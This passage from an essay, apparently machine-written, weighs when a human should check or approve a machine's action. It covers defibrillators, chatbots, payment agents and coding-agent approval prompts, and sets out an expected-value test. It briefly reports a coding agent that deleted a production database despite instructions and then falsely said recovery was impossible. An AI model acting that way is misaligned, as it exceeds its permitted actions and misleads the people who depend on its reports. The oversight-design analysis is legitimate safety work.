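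An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was negligent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The maker can also be liable for defects that arise later from its updates, or from its failure to supply security updates.

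Under the directive's recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. This is close to the reasoning behind ISO 14971 and should make it harder for a chatbot company to rely on a disclaimer. A court would still have to decide how much safety the public is entitled to expect from a chatbot that gives wrong advice about a headache.

Whether a user's mistake reduces compensation depends on who is hurt. If a bystander makes a mistake while using a defective AED, the patient can still recover full compensation from the manufacturer, because a third party's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice about their own symptoms is both user and victim, so a court may reduce or refuse compensation if they were at fault.

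### When an agent buys or pays for the wrong thing

The product-liability directive would not help the customer who lost the deposit, because it does not cover purely financial loss, such as $1,200 that an agent sends to a fraudster. It does cover death, injury, damage to property and the loss of non-professional data, so a developer could be liable if its agent destroyed someone's family photographs.

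The customer would therefore have to rely on contract, consumer and payment law. Claims under payment law often depend on whether the customer authorised the payment. In the United States, federal law limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised bank transfer, in many cases to $50 if they report a stolen card or password within two business days. But if they gave someone else access to the account, that person's transfers generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised. The law was written with people in mind, and how it applies to an AI agent is unsettled. If the customer approved the deposit with a tap or a face scan, the bank has a strong argument that they authorised it.

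Other rules may move the loss away from the customer:

- **Card purchases:** US credit-card customers can dispute charges for goods that never arrive or differ from what they agreed to buy.
- **Online shopping in the EU:** customers can usually cancel within 14 days without giving a reason. This would help if an agent ordered the wrong lamp, but not if it ordered the wrong pizza, because perishable food is exempt.
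- **Bank transfers in the UK:** since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims of fraud who were tricked into sending money by domestic transfer, up to £85,000. It is less clear what happens if the fraudster tricked only the agent.

None of these rules automatically makes the agent's developer pay. A customer could still sue for breach of contract or misleading claims, but few people would sue over $1,200. When the customer, bank or shop bears the loss, the developer has little financial reason to replace a weak approval prompt with a delay or a spending limit.

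### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people often blame an accident on the nearest human operator, even when that person had little control over the system. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator, she argues, absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

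One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control room light made it appear closed because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to handle a situation that years of automated flying had poorly prepared them for. Accounts of both accidents strongly emphasized human error.

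Two such cases show that this can happen, but not how often. The official investigations also criticised equipment and training, so the operators did not take all the blame. But the argument applies more strongly to one-time operators, who have even less preparation than pilots and usually have no say in how the system works. An approval prompt can make the problem worse by creating a record that the user said yes. The dispute over who would have answered for a bad Autoland landing shows that the same worry exists even for qualified pilots.

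The main reply to Elish is that a person with limited control can still behave badly. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on a phone. Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. Federal investigators criticised both Vasquez's inattention and Uber's poor supervision. Elish's argument explains why it seems wrong that only Vasquez faced charges, but it doesn't show that Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road, did nothing wrong.

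A one-time operator has not accepted a job like that, so their duties should be smaller, though they still have some. British banks can refuse to reimburse a fraud victim who ignored a specific warning through gross negligence, unless the customer was vulnerable. The FDA similarly separates ordinary use errors, which manufacturers should try to prevent through design, from *abnormal use*, a deliberate violation that no reasonable design could prevent.

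A warning should shift responsibility to the user only to the extent that they could understand it and had time to act on it. If a bank tells a customer that other people have reported a landlord's account for fraud, and the customer sends the deposit anyway, it is fair for the customer to bear at least part of the loss. A beginner who approves an agent's request to run `rm -rf ~` has also seen the command, but would not have understood that it deletes everything in their home directory, so the agent's developer should answer for the deleted files.

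## When a system should not depend on its user: a test applied to the cases

Long before anyone argues over who should pay for a user's mistake, a designer has decided what to ask of the user. The eight cases divide the work in very different ways:

| Case | Left to the user | Left to the machine or a professional | If the user does nothing | How well people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public defibrillator | Recognise the collapse, attach the pads, keep people clear and, on semi-automatic models, press the button | Reading the rhythm and deciding whether to shock | Once the pads are on, a semi-automatic AED gives no shock and a fully automatic one does | 226 of 236 untrained students gave a manikin a shock |
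| Telephone CPR | Describe the patient and do compressions | Recognising the arrest and giving instructions | The dispatcher keeps prompting, but nobody presses on the chest | 25 of 27 callers checked the breathing when asked about the chest rising; in another trial, none of 42 pressed deep enough |
| Robot guide | Decide whether to follow it | Choosing an exit and pointing to it | It keeps pointing | All 13 people who had seen it take a wrong turn followed it |
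| Watch that detects a lost pulse | Cancel a false alarm | Detecting the emergency and making the call | It calls the emergency services | Wearers cleared 15 of 16 mistaken check-ins |
| Emergency Autoland | Press one button and keep off the controls | The rest of the flight | It starts by itself in some situations | Nobody appears to have measured this |
| Chatbot asked about symptoms | Supply the facts, judge the answer and act on it | Suggesting causes and urgency | Nothing happens | Fewer than 45% chose the right course of action |
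| Coding agent's approval prompt | Judge a command | Writing and running the command | It usually waits | 143 of 1,053 testers stopped a dangerous command |
| Consumer agent | Check the goal, items, recipient and amount | Browsing, choosing and filling in forms | It varies; some requests expire | People caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either of two displays |

The figures come from very different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the cases. Some also overstate how well the average user would do, since Beckers and colleagues tested medical students and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested technology workers. Broadly, though, people did well at simple physical steps and at cancelling a false alarm about themselves, and badly at finding a mistake in a machine's work. The main exception is chest compressions, a physical task that untrained callers did poorly.

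### Who does the task better

The oldest way to divide work between people and machines is to give each task to whichever does it better. In 1951 a report edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts listed six things that people did better than the machines of the time and five that machines did better. The six included detecting faint sights and sounds, improvising and exercising judgement, and the five included responding quickly and doing many things at once. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the list against critics who find it too static and too general. They argue that it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that automating a task makes sense when the machine does it better.

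Some of the human strengths on Fitts's list depend on training, so a one-time operator has fewer of them. A stranger at an airport can see a relative's hand on the patient and improvise a way to move it, but hasn't learned the facts about heart rhythms that a trained operator could recall.

Critics also complain that the list ignores tasks that neither people nor machines do well. Judging within 30 seconds whether an unknown landlord is genuine is probably one of them. Assigning such a task to whichever does it better still produces bad decisions, so the designer should consider refusing the action or finding another way to judge it.

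### When a human check pays

A designer can also use both, with the machine proposing an action and a person checking it. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing between a person and a machine by expected value. Their method weighs the misses and false alarms of each by what they cost and by how often failures occur. Similar reasoning gives a test for adding a person to a machine that already works. The human check pays only if

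p·h·E > (1 − p)·w·O + D

- **p** is the chance that the machine's proposed action is wrong.
- **h** is the chance that the user stops a wrong action.
- **w** is the chance that the user blocks a right action or fails to carry it out.
- **E** is the loss when a wrong action goes ahead.
- **O** is the loss when a right action does not happen.
- **D** is the cost of the delay and effort each time the system asks.

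The left side is the average harm the user prevents, and the right side is the average harm the check causes. All losses have to be in the same unit, such as money or the chance of survival.

Suppose an agent pays bills and gets one in 100 wrong, at an average loss of $500. The user stops 40% of the wrong payments, so checking saves $2.00 per bill. The user also blocks 2% of the right payments, each of which leads to a $10 late fee, and spends time worth 10 cents on each bill. That costs about $0.30 per bill, so the check is well worth having. If the user became careless and stopped only 5% of wrong payments, checking would save only $0.25 per bill, less than it costs.

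The check would also cost more than it saved if the agent became ten times as reliable and the user stayed just as careful, because the saving would fall to $0.20 while the cost would hardly change. A human check that made sense for an early version of a product may therefore do net harm in a later one.

### The shock button

The field recordings of defibrillators supply most of the numbers for the shock button. Zijlstra and colleagues found that 44 of 1,091 shock advices were wrong, so p is 4.0%. In 41 cases (3.8%), the operator failed to deliver the shock or switched the device off, which gives a rough value for w. To favour the button, assume that pressing it takes no time (D = 0) and that the user is perfect at stopping wrong shocks (h = 1). The test then becomes:

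0.040 × E > 0.960 × 0.038 × O

Even this perfect user would justify the button only if a wrong shock did at least about 0.9 times as much harm as a missed one. People could still switch off a fully automatic AED, so it may be fairer to count only the 33 undelivered shocks, which lowers the threshold to about 0.7.

A wrong shock almost certainly does less harm than that on average. Only two of the 44 pieces of wrong advice led to a shock that changed the patient's rhythm. Even if both changes had been fatal, the average wrong shock would have reduced a patient's chance of survival by about 4.5%. A missed shock usually means waiting about two minutes for the next analysis, which reduces the chance of survival by roughly 14% to 20% at the usual rate of 7% to 10% per minute. On those figures, a wrong shock does at most about a third as much harm as a missed one. The ratio would be higher for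 people whose hearts were beating normally, but AEDs very rarely advise a shock for such people.

Real users also cannot reliably stop wrong shocks, because they cannot read the rhythm. In 28 of the 44 cases of wrong advice, the cause was how the operator had used the AED, and someone who has disturbed the analysis without realising it is unlikely to doubt the result. If users stopped 5% of wrong shocks, the button would do more good than harm only if a wrong shock did about 18 times as much harm as missing a needed one. An untrained passer-by may also miss more than 3.8% of needed shocks.

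Keeping people clear of the patient is a separate purpose and needs its own calculation. The wrong action here is giving a shock while someone is touching the patient. The user can see this contact but the machine cannot, so h could be high. But the experiments do not show that the button helps. In Hosmans's trial, rescuer and bystander were both clear more often with the fully automatic device. In Beckers's study, where the students had no bystander to manage, 95.8% gave a shock safely with the automatic device and 92.4% with the semi-automatic one, a difference that could be due to chance.

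A spoken warning and a short countdown can therefore do this job without letting a user who freezes prevent the shock. A button for pausing the countdown would add a risk, because people looking for a shock button, as three of Beckers's students were, could press it by mistake.

### The approval prompt

For approval prompts, the useful value of h is the share of dangerous commands that people stop after an automated check has let them through. In Anthropic's tester study, the check blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, and testers stopped six of the 116 it allowed, or about 5%. Together they would stop 943, raising detection from 89.0% to 89.6%.

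That gain is smaller than one might expect from people who stopped 13.6% of the commands overall. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, gives the usual argument for a second, imperfect check. If a person spots 80% of hazards, an AI system spots 70%, and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 6%. Radpour describes an AI system backing up a person, but the arithmetic is the same when a person backs up an AI system. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the automated check's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands instead of six. They mostly stopped commands that the check would have blocked anyway, presumably because some commands are easy to recognize as dangerous.

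The 89.6% was also calculated from separate results, because nobody tested people working behind the check. People may review a command less carefully if they know that software has already approved it, but seeing only a few prompts might make them more careful.

The value of half a percentage point depends on how many prompts people must answer to gain it. Suppose one in 10,000 commands that the check allows is dangerous and each prompt takes five seconds. People would have to answer about 193,000 prompts, which would take roughly 270 hours, for each dangerous command they stopped. If the agent asked only before a type of action that was dangerous one time in 100, they would need fewer than 2,000 prompts and under three hours. A prompt before the agent deletes a whole folder may therefore be worthwhile even if a prompt before every command is not.

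Studies of other decisions also suggest that a person adds most when the machine is not already better. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies of people and AI systems making decisions together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, but it did better where the AI system had not outperformed people. Anthropic's check was far better than the testers at stopping dangerous commands, so unsurprisingly they could add so little.

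### What the test leaves out

The test treats the user as an error detector, but people also have a right to decide some things whether or not they decide well. If a customer does not want an agent to send a message, that is a good reason to block it, even if the message is accurate and would do no harm, and it would be a mistake to count the refusal as the loss of a right action.

People also seem to mind being stopped more than being helped. In driving-simulator experiments described in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012), drivers readily accepted a car that braked when they had failed to, but were less willing to accept one that blocked a lane change, although blocking prevented accidents better than a warning did. The simulated system never misjudged the traffic, so its errors cannot explain the resistance. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest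 letting the driver override the system with some extra effort, for example by making the steering wheel stiffer instead of locking it.

Consent is worth asking for only if the person understands the question. Most customers can meaningfully consent to spending up to $30 on groceries, but a beginner cannot do the same for a line of code.

Some facts about what counts as a good result are known only to the user. Participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had personal standards for a correct answer, and these often changed while the agent worked. One noticed an error and decided it was acceptable. For this reason, the researchers expect user review to remain important even as models improve. The test can include such preferences, because a machine that has to guess them will often be wrong, and the user will easily notice.

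Averages can also hide large differences between users. In Dong's defibrillator study, nearly all the youngest adults attached both pads, but only about a third of the oldest did. A human check could help on average and still harm the people most likely to need the device, so a manufacturer should do the calculation for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends having a competent, trained person approve each decision that exceeds a set value or affects vulnerable people. The extra check should therefore come from someone other than the user, since another prompt would only give a vulnerable user more to do.

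The hardest number to obtain is p, because a new agent has no record and its error rate may change during a session. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) examined two sets of records of AI agents at work and found that errors were easier to predict when the agent's earlier errors were taken into account. The analysis was exploratory and some error labels were provisional, but it supports more caution after an agent makes a mistake.

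A maker that does not know p cannot use the test to justify removing the user and has no basis for claiming that the user makes the product safe. It can still reduce E by restricting what the agent can affect, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls *sandboxing*.

### The case for keeping a weak check

Many researchers would resist removing people on the basis of such calculations. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers should support human oversight better instead of giving up on it. Agents can combine steps in so many ways that nobody can list or test every failure in advance. A person watching the agent may notice a failure that no test covered.

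This argument is strongest for rare and novel failures. An automated check could miss every case of a new kind of failure, while a few users might notice something odd. Even a 5% chance of stopping a catastrophic failure could justify a lot of effort. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database despite repeated instructions restricting changes, then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. A user who doubted that report could have tried to recover the data anyway and saved it.

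However, noticing a novel failure requires some idea of what is normal, and nearly everything a system does is unusual to a first-time user. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that someone who monitors a system needs a signal that separates a bad action from an unusual one.

A related argument treats human skill as a reserve for when the automated check breaks down. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how easily an organisation can lose this reserve. In the paper's example, a better automated checker raises the share of errors detected from 86.8% to 99.3% while it is working. Because it works so well, the organisation stops giving its staff practice. When the checker first fails, its staff detect only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at an organisation with the weaker checker.

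These numbers are illustrative, but there is some evidence of the same problem in medicine. After clinics introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. Gan and Gan caution that the study was observational, so lost skill may not be the whole explanation. Some regulators already require practice. Nuclear reactor operators in the United States must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months to keep an active licence.

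The reserve argument is a good reason to keep dispatchers, pilots and programmers in practice, but it does not support relying on a one-time operator, who has no practised skill to preserve. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automation can expand the problems with human operators instead of eliminating them, including when it leaves operators responsible for abnormal conditions. Mitchell and colleagues agree that people are least prepared for rare events. Many of their remedies, such as regular practice without AI, rotation between tasks and planted errors that test whether reviewers are paying attention, need an employer to organise them.

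A weak check can also give a maker an excuse not to build a better one. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analysed 695 documented incidents involving AI agents, including some failures that an approval checkpoint would have missed. What users could see, stop and undo depended on how the agent was set up as well as on the underlying model.

The best compromise seems to be to let users stop the machine without requiring them to approve what it does. A stop button does almost no harm when nobody uses it, because correct actions go ahead without approval, and it still lets an alert user catch a strange failure. It has to be hard to press by accident, and it is useful only if the action is slow enough to interrupt. A payment that normally leaves immediately, for example, would need a delay.

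### What to leave with the user, and when to refuse

The user should keep the tasks for which they have evidence or preferences that the machine lacks. These include stating the goal, reporting what they see or feel, and choosing between results when the choice is mainly a matter of taste. The user also has to do what the machine physically cannot, such as sticking defibrillator pads on a chest. The designer should not leave the user any tasks that require expert knowledge, such as reading a heart rhythm or a typed command.

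Sometimes a designer has to split a single task between the user and the device. For example, most of the people tested by Hansen and colleagues failed to activate the child setting on an AED. The device could ask whether the patient is under eight and change the dose itself after a simple answer. The user would still judge the patient's age but would not have to search for a key or a button.

When the user has failed to do something urgent, the machine can either warn them or act. Inagaki and Sheridan show why acting prevents more accidents. If a car recognises 90% of the times a driver fails to brake when necessary, braking by itself can prevent up to 90% of those accidents, while only sounding a warning can prevent up to 45% if half of drivers respond in time. But braking when the road is clear could cause a rear-end collision, while a mistaken warning is mostly annoying. The machine should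 act by itself only when it is accurate enough for the accidents it prevents to outweigh those it causes.

Refusal can be compared with the other options in the same way. Suppose that refusing to pay the $1,200 deposit when the request is genuine would lose the customer the apartment, at a cost of $300. Refusing would then be better only if more than one in five such requests were fraudulent. Refusal is reasonable much more often if the customer has a slower way to pay. If they can use their bank's app, at a cost of perhaps $5 in time and trouble, refusing would be better as long as more than about one request in 120 was fraudulent, even if they went on to pay half of the fraudulent requests through the app.

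Together, these arguments suggest the following rules:

1. Make the action reversible if possible, and then do it without asking. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, trial runs and a recycle bin for deleted files.
2. If the machine lacks a fact that the user has, such as whether they have visited an apartment, ask for the fact instead of for approval.
3. Refuse an action that could do serious, irreversible harm if neither the machine nor the user can judge it in time and waiting is fairly safe. Anthropic's automated check has a category of this kind, which includes sending secrets to an outside destination. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.
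4. If waiting is dangerous as well, bring in a professional. A chatbot that cannot rule out a heart attack should tell the user to call an ambulance, and ideally offer to place the call.
5. If no professional can take over in time, let the machine act if it does so more reliably than the user would. This is the case for the fully automatic defibrillator and for Autoland when the only pilot is unconscious.
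6. Become stricter when an automated check fails or the machine has just made a mistake. In Gan and Gan's example, accepting false alarms 20% of the time instead of 5% raises detection during a breakdown from 21.5% to 50.6%, with no extra skill. Handing a beginner the decisions that the check can no longer make would do the opposite of what they need.

Refusals and prompts lose their value if people switch them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had used the mode that skips permission prompts or told the agent not to ask again about typed commands. A designer should therefore make the system refuse only a narrow set of actions, explain each refusal in a sentence, and offer a safe way to finish the task, so that users are less tempted to switch off protections that also cover other actions.
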